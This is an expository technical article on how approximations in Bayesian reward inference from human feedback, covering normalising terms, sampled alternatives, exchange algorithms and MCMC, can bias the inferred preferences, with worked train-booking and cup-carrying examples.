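# Approximation error in inferring human preferences from feedback

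## What is inferred from feedback, and where approximation enters

Preference inference is the statistical problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. Designers of robots and language models need it because hardly anyone can write a formula for a machine to maximise that covers everything that matters in even a simple task. People find it easier to demonstrate the task, choose between two results or correct a mistake, and an algorithm then infers their preferences from that evidence. This inference has a standard mathematical form, but computers can carry it out exactly only for small problems, so practical systems use an easier calculation whose answer should be close to the exact one. The difference between the two answers is the approximation error. If the error were always in the same direction, a system could consistently get people's preferences wrong even with a sound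 model of their behaviour and plenty of evidence.

The principal is the person or group whose preferences the system is meant to learn. Feedback, such as comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, is the evidence about those preferences. A reward function, which nobody observes directly, represents the preferences by giving a score to each outcome or action. A human model links the reward function to the feedback by giving the probability of each piece of feedback if a given reward function described the principal.

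Bayes' rule turns these parts into an inference. For a reward function r and feedback D,

P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / P(D)

The prior P(r) is how plausible r was before any feedback arrived, and P(D | r) comes from the human model. P(D) is the same for every r and makes the probabilities sum to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach for an algorithm that observes an expert; "inverse reinforcement learning" usually means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The left-hand side, computed without approximation, is the exact posterior. It follows correctly from the prior, the human model and the feedback, but it may still be wrong if the prior or the human model is poor.

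### Choice as noisy maximisation

A human model has to allow for mistakes. If an algorithm treated every choice as the best available, one slip would rule out the principal's real reward function for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which makes better options exponentially more likely and no option impossible:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Z(r), where Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every available option c′

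Here c is the option the principal chose. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the principal picks the better option. When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best option. The normalising term Z(r) is the sum of the weights of all the options the principal could have chosen, and dividing each weight by it gives a probability.

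Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argued in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this formula covers many of the ways people give feedback, provided the designer specifies a set of options and a "grounding function" that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the principal could have taken, though nobody lists them. When someone can switch a robot off, the options are "off" and leaving it alone. "Off" maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone maps to the path it was about to complete. Where an option maps to several behaviours, as the instruction to avoid a rug does, the formula uses their average reward.

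Jeon and colleagues also justified the exponential form. If all that is known about the principal is that the expected reward of a choice falls short of the best by some fixed amount, the Boltzmann distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution, so it assumes the least beyond that. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. They warned that when options are implicit, the designer has to guess what the principal was choosing among, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

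With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

With β at 1, the principal picks A 73 percent of the time when A scores one point higher, and 88 percent of the time when it scores two points higher. The same curve arises if the principal adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each score and picks the larger total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places this curve in a wider family in which each kind of noise produces its own curve. Bradley–Terry is the common choice for language models. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. Training finds the parameters that make the recorded comparisons most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*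 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this procedure in statistical terms.

### An exact posterior worked by hand

Suppose an assistant books train journeys, and three reward functions are possible. Haste mainly rewards speed, Thrift a low fare, and Calm a quiet carriage. Each has a prior probability of one third. β is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so each extra point of reward doubles an option's weight.

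The assistant observes two choices. On the first trip, only a fast train and a cheap train run, and the principal takes the fast one. On the second, a quiet train also runs, and the principal takes it.

| Candidate | Scores: fast, cheap, quiet | P(fast, from two) | P(quiet, from three) | Product | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | 3, 0, 2 | 8/9 | 4/13 | 0.274 | 35.1% |
| Thrift | 0, 3, 1 | 1/9 | 2/11 | 0.020 | 2.6% |
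| Calm | 1, 0, 3 | 2/3 | 8/11 | 0.485 | 62.3% |

Under Haste, the three trains have weights 8, 1 and 4, so the quiet train has a probability of 4/13. The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.779; the equal priors cancel. Averaged over the posterior, the quiet train scores 2.60, the fast one 1.68 and the cheap one 0.08. The assistant should therefore book the quiet train, though there is about a one in three chance that the principal would have preferred the fast one.

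Haste gives the quiet train twice the weight that Thrift does, but its normalising term, the total weight of all the options, is also larger (13 against 11), so the second choice favours Haste over Thrift by a factor of only 1.7. Adding five points to every train under Haste would change nothing, because the weight of the chosen train and the normalising term would both grow 32-fold. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes this as calibration, meaning that a reward function does not become more probable by scoring everything highly.

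### Two sums that grow out of reach

The example needed one sum over trains and another over candidates, and both grow quickly. A robot that can step in four directions has about a trillion possible paths of twenty steps, and Z(r) has to cover all of them. An efficient algorithm can compute the sum on a small map. For a robot arm, the paths form a continuum, so the sum becomes an integral. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) starts from the fact that nobody can evaluate this integral exactly. The integral also has a different value for each candidate reward function, so it would have to be computed separately for each one.

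A common alternative is to consider one action at a time, which keeps the list of options short but makes each option harder to score. An action's score is its Q-value, the total future reward if the principal takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and finding Q-values requires solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original Bayesian method solves such a problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times in one inference.

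The other sum, P(D), runs over reward functions. Ten features with ten possible weights each already give ten billion candidates, and the parameters of a neural network are far more numerous. Part of this cost is avoidable. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples a distribution by a random walk whose long-run visits match it, and to decide on a step it needs only the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions. For a single observed choice c that ratio is

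P(r₁ | c) / P(r₂ | c) = [exp(β × r₁(c)) × P(r₁)] / [exp(β × r₂(c)) × P(r₂)] × Z(r₂) / Z(r₁)

P(D) has dropped out, but the two normalising terms remain because they depend on the reward function. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay coined the term "doubly intractable" for such distributions in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006), which explains that standard MCMC does not apply to them.

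Half of this difficulty does not arise when feedback compares two responses, because the normalising term has only two parts. So in language-model training, approximation enters mainly through how the many reward functions that could explain the data are handled. In learning from demonstrations, it also enters through how the alternatives to the demonstrated behaviour are handled.

If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no general-purpose algorithm will remove the problem. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the classic results, which concern networks that build a joint distribution out of many small conditional ones and can represent a very wide range of inference problems. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode the question of whether any assignment of true and false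 satisfies a logical formula, which no known method can answer efficiently in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed margin of the true probability is also NP-hard. Randomised algorithms do not help unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

These hardness results describe the worst case. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an efficient randomised approximation for networks whose conditional probabilities are not too extreme, and Huggins concludes that near-determinism causes the difficulty. The Boltzmann model is loosely similar, in that a moderate β gives every option a real chance of being chosen, while a very large β makes the principal almost deterministic. The hardness results do rule out an efficient approximation method with guaranteed accuracy on every problem. A method's accuracy on one kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence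 about its accuracy on another.

### Four sources of error

A system can infer the wrong preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with approximation, and the remedies differ.

Misspecification is error in the human model or the prior. Most systems fix β as a constant, which treats every judgement as equally reliable and every mistake as random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that human mistakes often run in one direction. In a famous experiment, most people judged it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. Horter and colleagues simulated annotators with this bias using data in which three out of four labels preferred the biased answer. A Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1 converges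 on such labels to an advantage of about 1.1 points for the wrong answer, and more labels of the same kind only make that estimate more precise.

A Bradley–Terry fit can misrank items even when the majority prefers the better item in every comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which evaluators attend more closely to some comparisons than to others, and the fit ranks one pair the wrong way round even with unlimited data. Bradley–Terry treats the log odds of each preference as a difference between two fixed scores, so the log odds around any cycle of comparisons must sum to zero. Uneven attention breaks this rule, so no set of scores reproduces the data, and the best-fitting scores can reverse a pair.

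Several reward functions can also fit the same behaviour equally well. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items, up to such a constant, only if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. For example, if annotators compare poems only with other poems, their choices don't show how a poem ranks against a recipe.

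Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how ambiguous the reward remains after infinite data, for several kinds of feedback. Even perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann demonstrator cannot rule out "potential shaping", which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state. This adds a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. Over a whole trajectory, these cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the demonstrator's choices stay the same.

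Noise can reduce ambiguity about the reward. Error-free comparisons show only how a person ranks the options. Under Boltzmann noise, errors become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so their frequency also shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly that form. The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if the system acts in the setting where it learned, but it can be serious if the system acts in a different one.

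When several reward functions fit the feedback equally well, an exact posterior preserves the ambiguity by keeping them in the same proportions as in the prior, however much feedback arrives. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards consistent with the feedback the feasible set, and observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the true one. This is an approximation error relative to the exact posterior, even when the chosen member fits every observation.

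Too little data is a separate cause of uncertainty, a point Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two train journeys are too few to settle whether Haste or Calm is right, so a wide posterior at that point is not an error in the calculation. Twenty journeys would probably be enough, because Haste and Calm predict different choices.

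Finally, approximation error comes only from the algorithm, and enough computation would remove it. To isolate it, a researcher has to hold the prior, human model and data fixed and change only the method. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes such an experiment, which computes one posterior from the same choices in four ways. In a simulation where the principal's true preferences are known, comparing an algorithm's output with them combines errors from the prior, human model, data and approximation, which can offset one another. For example, an approximation that spreads probability too widely may look like an improvement when the human model is overconfident.

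### What counts as a systematic bias

Approximation can distort a posterior in several ways. The simplest is a shifted mean, where the algorithm's average score for an outcome is higher or lower than the exact one. In the train example, the exact average for the fast train is 1.68. An algorithm that left out the normalising terms would multiply only the weights of the chosen trains. It would give 64 percent to Haste and 32 percent to Calm, and its average for the fast train would be 2.24.

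An approximate posterior can have the right mean but the wrong width. Coverage measures how often intervals that are supposed to contain the true value with a given probability actually contain it. If the exact posterior is normal and an algorithm returns the right mean but half the right standard deviation, the system will be too confident in its estimate, and its 95 percent intervals will contain the true value only about 67 percent of the time.

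Missing alternatives are harder to notice. Rounding Thrift's probability from 2.6 percent down to zero barely changes the average scores. But Bayes' rule multiplies, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence. If the principal takes the cheap train over the fast one on the next four trips, exact updating raises Thrift to 68 percent, while the algorithm that dropped Thrift assigns 99 percent to Calm.

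Each of these errors may be random or persistent. One hundred independent draws from the exact posterior would estimate Calm's 62.3 percent with a typical error of about five percentage points, and ten thousand draws with about half a point. Repeated runs scatter around the right answer, so averaging them reduces this random error, but it does not reduce the error from leaving out the normalising terms, which gives the same 32 percent on every run.

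The omission in the train example favours Haste and Thrift over Calm for every principal who faces the same timetable. It multiplies each candidate's weight by that candidate's own normalising terms, 117 for Haste, 99 for Thrift and 33 for Calm, and these figures depend only on which trains were running. This makes it worse than a persistent error that favours Haste for one principal and Calm for the next, which need not distort what a system infers about people in general.

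## Estimating what else the person could have done

A demonstration is evidence about someone's preferences only when compared with what they could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The purchase is evidence that the shopper likes flashy packaging if they also looked at a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it, but not if they never noticed that packet.

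The normalising term Z(r) expresses this comparison mathematically. Using the wrong list of options, as in the peanut example, is misspecification. Even with the right list, a robot usually has to replace Z(r) with something easier to compute, and each replacement distorts the posterior differently.

### Four ways to handle the normalising term

Hoegerman and Losey sorted roboticists' existing methods into three groups. The first leaves out the normalising term. The second samples trajectories (complete paths through the task) at random and averages their weights, exp(β × reward). This average differs from the integral only by a factor equal to the size of the space of trajectories, which is the same for every reward function and so cancels. The third uses the weight of the single best trajectory. They added a method from statistics, double Metropolis–Hastings, which arranges the calculation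 so that the normalising terms cancel.

They illustrated the problem with a robot that is learning how to carry a cup. It can hold the cup at any angle s from 0 radians (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and only two reward functions are possible:

Horizontal: r(s) = −5 × (s + 1)

Vertical: r(s) = −(π/2 − s)

Horizontal and Vertical each have a prior probability of one half. Suppose β is 1 and the principal demonstrates s = 0. The demonstration has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.0067, under Horizontal and exp(−π/2), or 0.208, under Vertical. The normalising integrals have exact solutions in this small problem.

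| Treatment | Term for Horizontal | Term for Vertical | Probability of Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.00135 | 0.792 | 95.0% |
| Maximum weight | 0.00674 | 1 | 82.8% |
| Left out | 1 | 1 | 3.1% |

The exact calculation favours Horizontal, as expected, because the principal has shown the best possible angle under Horizontal and the worst possible under Vertical. Leaving out the normalising terms reverses this result. Every angle scores between −12.9 and −5 under Horizontal and between −1.6 and 0 under Vertical, so without those terms Vertical is favoured whatever angle the principal shows, and a larger β increases its lead. If the terms are estimated by averaging over sampled angles, the answer approaches the exact 95 percent as the number of samples grows.

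### When the shortcuts are accurate

Leaving the term out does no harm if it has the same value for every reward function. Hoegerman and Losey worked out when this happens if the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height and tilt, and the weights form a vector of length one. They require the features of the possible trajectories to form a sphere centred at zero. This is slightly too strict, since a filled ball would also work. The trajectories only need to spread evenly in every direction of the feature space. Few real tasks meet either condition. For example, distance from the table is never negative, so its values can't balance around zero.

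They proved that the maximum rule's error goes to zero as β goes to infinity, because the best trajectory then outweighs all the others. At moderate β, the rule doesn't account for how many other trajectories are nearly as good. Dividing the exact integral by the maximum weight gives a rough measure of the range of good angles, which is 0.20 radians under Horizontal and 0.79 under Vertical. The maximum rule treats these ranges as equal, so it favours Vertical by a factor of four compared with the exact calculation. In general, it favours reward functions under which many options are nearly as good as the best. The effect can be small, as in the train example, where the rule would give Calm 65 percent instead of the exact 62 percent.

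The proof assumes a finite list of trajectories with a single best one, so its result needs a qualification for angles, which are continuous. As β grows, the range of good angles shrinks under both reward functions but stays about five times narrower under Horizontal, so the odds from the maximum rule stay wrong by a factor of about five. This hardly matters after a demonstration at s = 0, because both the maximum rule and the exact calculation give Horizontal a probability close to 100 percent. If the principal instead holds the cup 15 degrees from horizontal, the maximum rule gives Horizontal a probability of 50 percent at every β, while the exact probability rises towards 83 percent. However, a highly rational principal would almost never demonstrate that angle under either reward function, so the error averaged over likely demonstrations still goes to zero.

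Hoegerman and Losey also showed that for large enough β the maximum rule is at least as accurate as sampling, since a finite sample can miss the best trajectory. In 100 runs of the cup example with ten sampled angles each, sampling was more accurate at β = 0.5 and the maximum rule was more accurate at β = 5. The β at which the maximum rule becomes more accurate depends on the task, so a designer needs some idea of how reliable the principal is to choose between the two.

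### The bias in a sampled average

Sampling biases the likelihood, even though the sample average is right in expectation, because the likelihood divides by that average. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) notes that one over an unbiased estimate of the normalising term is consistent, so it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but is biased for any finite number of samples.

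The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let m be the true average weight of the alternatives under some reward function, and let c be the standard deviation of the weights divided by m. The average over N independent samples is m × (1 + e), where e is a random error with mean zero and variance c²/N. When e is small, log(1 + e) is close to e − e²/2. Taking expectations gives

E[log of the sampled average] ≈ log m − c² / (2N)

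The logarithm is too low on average because an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The log-likelihood of K demonstrations subtracts this logarithm K times, so its expected value is too high by about

K × c² / (2N)

The error depends on the reward function through c, so it doesn't cancel when reward functions are compared. If a fraction p of the alternatives are equally good and the rest have almost no weight, c² is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when half the alternatives are good and 9 when a tenth are. Sampling therefore favours reward functions under which few alternatives are good, whereas the maximum rule tends to do the opposite. With 100 sampled alternatives and 100 demonstrations, a reward function under which a tenth are good gains 4 units of log-likelihood over one under which half are, which multiplies the odds in its favour by about 55.

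More demonstrations don't remove this bias, because each one adds bias as well as real evidence. When two reward functions predict very different behaviour, the evidence far outweighs the bias. In the cup example, c² is 2.9 for Horizontal and 0.2 for Vertical, so using 100 samples creates a bias of 0.014 units per demonstration towards Horizontal, while a typical demonstration provides two or three units of real evidence. The bias matters more when the reward functions predict similar behaviour. Suppose the robot knows that the principal wants the cup horizontal and has to learn how steeply the reward falls as the cup tilts. The true slope is 5, but with 100 sampled angles the expected log-likelihood peaks at about 5.1. More demonstrations narrow the posterior around that peak without moving it. After roughly 2,500 demonstrations, the error equals one posterior standard deviation, and further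 demonstrations make the robot increasingly confident in the wrong slope.

The two percent error in the slope is for a cup with only one angle. If an arm has seven joints and the reward penalises each joint's angle independently in the same way, 1 + c² is the product of seven such factors, so it rises from 3.9 to about 14,000. At that point 100 samples are almost useless, and the formula itself no longer holds because it assumes small errors. If one trajectory in a thousand is good, 100 random samples miss every good one 90 percent of the time. When they do, the estimated normalising term is far too small, which makes the reward function look far too probable.

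In any single run, random error is usually larger than the bias. For Horizontal with 100 samples, the random error has a standard deviation of about 0.17 units per demonstration, while the bias is 0.015. Averaging over runs with fresh samples would reduce the random error but not the bias. But a robot that stores one set of alternatives and reuses it repeats the random error too, so its estimates are skewed toward the same reward functions for every principal.

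A robot that samples alternatives is in effect working with a reduced list, so experiments by Freedman and colleagues hint at how sampling might affect its confidence. They simulated a person demonstrating routes through four grids containing lava, and varied the set of routes that the robot treated as possible. When the robot's set was a subset of the real one and both contained the best route, the robot tended to be overconfident. When its set was too large, it tended to be underconfident. These are only tendencies, since a robot that treated the demonstrated route as the only possible one would learn nothing and keep its prior.

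*On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) describes an alternative that estimates the likelihood itself without bias. The method writes the reciprocal of the normalising term as an infinite series, stops adding terms at a random point, and corrects for the terms it omits. But each term in the series requires its own estimate of the normalising term, and Haran and colleagues judge that the method takes a lot of computation.

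### Aiming the samples at good behaviour

A cheaper improvement is to sample where the weights are large. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a chosen distribution q and divides each weight by the probability that q gave the trajectory, which corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others:

Z(r) ≈ average of exp(r(ξ)) / q(ξ), over trajectories ξ drawn from q

Here the reward r includes β. The best q is proportional to exp(r(ξ)), because it makes every term in the average equal. This is the Boltzmann distribution, so the ideal sampler would already behave like the principal.

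Roboticists use this method mostly in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories and usually looks for the single best-fitting reward function rather than computing a posterior. An influential version, *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), alternates between two steps. It adjusts the reward function, a neural network, to make the demonstrations more probable. Then it trains a robot controller to do well under the new reward function while keeping its behaviour varied. The controller's trajectories become the next samples. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the controller need not be optimal, and that a few steps of training after each update can be enough. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the normalising term the main computational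 challenge.

The correction works only if q produces the good trajectories. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) warn that the estimate can have very high variance when q misses trajectories with large weights. A missed trajectory also adds nothing to the estimated normalising term, so training can raise its reward without penalty. If the sample contains nothing like the demonstrations, the algorithm can increase their reward without limit. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel report that this happened often when the training batches were small. They added the demonstrations to the sample, so that raising a demonstration's reward also raises the normalising term. This prevents the unlimited increase, but the estimate still omits good behaviour that appears in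 neither the demonstrations nor the controller's samples.

Some earlier methods left out the division by q. Omitting it can make the estimate more stable, but it changes what is inferred. Training then fits a model in which the principal's behaviour is proportional to q(ξ) × exp(r(ξ)), so the reward function only has to account for the difference between the principal's behaviour and the sampler's. If the sampler imitates the principal perfectly, the best-fitting reward function is flat. Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested the omission on 40 demonstrations of a simulated moving point, drawn from a distribution they knew. Without the division, their method recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated how much the paths varied, as one would expect if the reward function were too weak.

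Good predictions can hide this error. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) modelled how 406 Twitter users moved between topics over the day, with the importance weights set to one for numerical stability. The model predicted the final distribution of users with 58 percent less error than a standard time-series method. But nobody knows the users' true reward function, so this accuracy isn't evidence that the learned one is right.

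Finn, Levine and Abbeel's robot experiments show more clearly that a method can produce good behaviour without learning a good reward function. They taught a two-armed robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, with 20 to 30 demonstrations for each task. An older method that draws all its samples from one fixed distribution never placed the dish correctly, while guided cost learning always did. In the pouring task, the controller that guided cost learning trained while learning the reward function succeeded 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the older method. But when the researchers used the learned reward function to train a new controller for a new cup position, success fell to 34 percent. They attribute the drop to the reward function explaining the demonstrations only near the trajectories that the algorithm sampled.

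*X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022) provides a guarantee on the sampling itself, for tasks where every acceptable trajectory obeys known constraints. Its sampler adds random constraints that each remove about half of the trajectories, until only one remains. Averages over its samples are, in expectation, within a fixed factor of the correct value, but the sampler needs a solver for NP-hard problems. In navigation tests, all of its trajectories obeyed the constraints, while at least 60 percent of those from competing methods broke them. The method's estimate of the training gradient divides by a sampled sum, so it has the bias of one over an average unless every sampled trajectory has the same transition probability. This bias would remain even with perfect samples, although Ding and Xue state that the estimate would then be unbiased.

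### Cancelling the term

The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues never estimates the normalising term. It is a form of MCMC in which each step proposes a new reward function r′ and either moves there or stays at the current one, r. Before deciding, the algorithm simulates a demonstration ξ* from a principal who has the proposed reward function. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, it then moves with probability min(1, A), where for a single real demonstration ξ

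A = [P(r′) / P(r)] × [exp(β × r′(ξ)) / exp(β × r(ξ))] × [exp(β × r(ξ*)) / exp(β × r′(ξ*))]

The first two factors compare the priors and the real demonstration's weights. The last factor replaces Z(r)/Z(r′), and its average over simulated demonstrations equals that ratio.

The train example shows why. Consider only the trip with three trains, and suppose the algorithm is at Haste and proposes Calm. The simulated principal prefers a quiet carriage, so they pick the quiet train with probability 8/11, the fast train with probability 2/11 and the cheap one with probability 1/11. The last factor is then 4/8, 8/2 or 1/1 respectively, and its average is 8/11 × 1/2 + 2/11 × 4 + 1/11 × 1 = 13/11, which is the ratio of the normalising term for Haste (13) to the one for Calm (11).

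Murray and colleagues proved that the random walk is correct with this estimate, although having the right average doesn't guarantee that, as the bias in the sampled average showed. Once the walk has settled into the exact posterior, it is as likely to move from r to r′ through a given simulated demonstration as to move back through the same one, so it stays at the exact posterior. Noise in the estimate causes extra rejections, which slow the walk but don't bias it.

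The proof requires a perfect draw from the simulated principal. A computer can produce one for three trains, but rarely for a robot arm. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Faming Liang introduced in 2010, replaces the perfect draw with the end point of a second, inner random walk over trajectories. This makes the method practical, but the proof's guarantee no longer holds. Haran and colleagues point out that the theory requires both walks to grow long together, so lengthening only the outer walk doesn't remove the error. They tested the method on a statistical model of a 30-by-30 grid of coloured cells. The results failed a diagnostic when the inner walk had 80 updates and passed with 100 or more, though the number needed varies by problem.

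In Hoegerman and Losey's version, the inner walk starts from one of the principal's own demonstrations, so running too few steps also biases the robot toward its initial beliefs. If the walk barely moves, the simulated demonstration is nearly the same as the real one. With a single demonstration, the last two factors of A then cancel and only the prior remains, so the robot learns too little from the principal.

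### Simulated people and real ones

Hoegerman and Losey compared the four treatments in three simulated tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. For each task, they simulated 100 people with randomly drawn reward weights and generated three demonstrations per person from the Boltzmann model. They did this at two noise levels, β = 5 and β = 25. Below 5, the simulated people behaved almost at random, and above 25 they always chose the best trajectory. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the average of the robot's posterior.

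Leaving out the normalising term gave the largest error in every task, and double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest at both noise levels. In the pushing task at β = 5, its advantage over each of the three alternatives was statistically significant. In the cup example, double Metropolis–Hastings took only 20 percent longer than sampling or the maximum rule for the same number of steps.

The comparison of the four methods is reasonably good evidence about approximation error, even though the researchers had no exact posterior to compare with. All four methods received the same data, and the simulated people followed the human model perfectly. If the robot's prior matches the distribution that produced the weights, no method can have a lower average squared error than the mean of the exact posterior, so a method whose error is clearly larger than another's must be losing accuracy in its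 approximation. The comparison can't show how much error remains in the best of the four.

In the user study, ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks, teaching it three different objectives for each. The researchers showed them the ideal motion first, so the participants were conveying assigned preferences and not their own. The study also compared two human models. One treated each correction as a separate choice, and the other allowed a correction to build on the previous ones. The second gave lower errors overall, but this improvement came from the human model, not the approximation method. Under that model, double Metropolis–Hastings had a lower error in the weights than each alternative, and the robot's resulting motion was closer to the ideal one.

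### One simulated demonstration or several

Hoegerman and Losey's published algorithm differs from the exact exchange algorithm only in how it handles separate demonstrations. Given K demonstrations, the exchange algorithm needs K simulated ones, but Hoegerman and Losey's rule simulates a single trajectory and counts it K times. *Modelling Populations of Interaction Networks via Distance Metrics* (2022) states the general requirement that the auxiliary data set lie in the same space as the observed data.

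We can test this reuse on its own in the cup example. Suppose the simulated trajectories are perfect draws, the walk always proposes the other reward function, and the principal shows s = 0 every time. The table gives the long-run odds in favour of Horizontal.

| Demonstrations | K simulated trajectories (exact) | One trajectory counted K times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 6,900 to 1 | 65 to 1 |
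| 10 | 6 trillion to 1 | 225 to 1 |

The two rules agree for one demonstration. For three, the published rule gives Horizontal a probability of 98.5 percent, while the exact rule gives 99.99 percent. The exact odds multiply with each demonstration, while the odds from the published rule grow by a constant amount.

With more varied demonstrations, the published rule leaves the robot underconfident no matter how many it sees. If a principal who wants the cup horizontal gives unlimited demonstrations with the noise that the Boltzmann model predicts at β = 1, the robot's probability for Horizontal settles at 86 percent. For a principal who wants the cup vertical, the probability for Vertical settles at 98 percent. This happens because the rule counts one simulated trajectory K times, which gives it as much influence as all the real demonstrations together. An unusual draw can therefore move the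 walk to the wrong reward function, however much evidence there is against it.

This rule does worst when it jumps between two very different reward functions. When the proposed reward function is very close to the current one, the random part of each decision is small and averages out over many steps, and in the limit of tiny steps the published rule gives the exact posterior. For larger steps, reuse makes the random part of log A larger by a factor of √K than it would be with separate draws. Hoegerman and Losey proposed nearby reward functions and used only three demonstrations in their simulations, so the effect on their results was probably modest. It would be more serious for a robot that learns from hundreds of demonstrations, unless the steps were very short. Their measure of error was also a poor way to detect the effect, because the average of a posterior can be accurate even when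 its spread is far too wide.

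## Sampling reward functions with Markov chains

Even if a robot can compute the probability of its feedback under any single reward function, it still has to sum over all the reward functions to compute the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids that sum by averaging over the reward functions that a random walk visits. The result would be exact with unlimited steps, but a limited number of steps can introduce several kinds of error, some of which distort the posterior in a predictable direction.

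The standard rule for such a walk is Metropolis–Hastings. The algorithm proposes a random change to the current reward function and divides the proposal's posterior probability by the current one's. If the ratio is at least one, the walk moves to the proposal. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. If it stays, the current reward function is counted again as a sample. In the train example, Calm has a posterior probability of 62.3 percent and Haste 35.1 percent. The walk accepts every proposed move from Haste to Calm but only 56 percent of those from Calm to Haste (35.1/62.3), which keeps its visits in proportion to the posterior.

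### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir applied this rule to tasks in which each state has its own reward. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, restricts rewards to a grid with spacing δ and works as follows.

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy, the best action in every state.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values under the new rewards, assuming that the principal keeps to the old policy. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, re-plan, starting from the old policy.
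4. Use the Q-values to compute the likelihood, multiply it by the prior, and divide by the same product for the current reward function.
5. Accept or reject the proposal, and return to step 2.

Step 3 saves time because a small change in the rewards often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and otherwise usually changes it only slightly. The output is the average of the sampled reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the exact posterior mean has the lowest expected loss, so an error in the sampled mean can lead to the wrong behaviour.

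Their published formula contains an error that more sampling would not remove. It omits the likelihood's normalising term as if it were a constant that cancels in step 4, but that term changes with the reward function. Without it, adding c to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ) and makes each observed action look exp(βc/(1 − γ)) times more probable, although the principal's behaviour would be the same. A sampler that followed the formula literally would therefore favour reward functions that give every state a high reward. The likelihood that Bajgar and colleagues use includes the normalising sum over actions, so it doesn't have this bias.

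### Walking through action values

PolicyWalk has to plan because it goes from rewards to Q-values. The opposite calculation is easy, since the immediate reward is the Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the expectation is over the next state s′. ValueWalk, the algorithm that Bajgar and colleagues introduced, therefore proposes Q-values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to evaluate the prior. An extra factor, a determinant, corrects for how the conversion stretches and shrinks the space, though in practice leaving it out made no significant difference.

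To keep the formula smooth, they replaced the maximum with an average weighted towards high Q-values. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the algorithm subtracts too little and the converted rewards are slightly too high. This bias shrinks as the weighting concentrates more on the highest Q-values.

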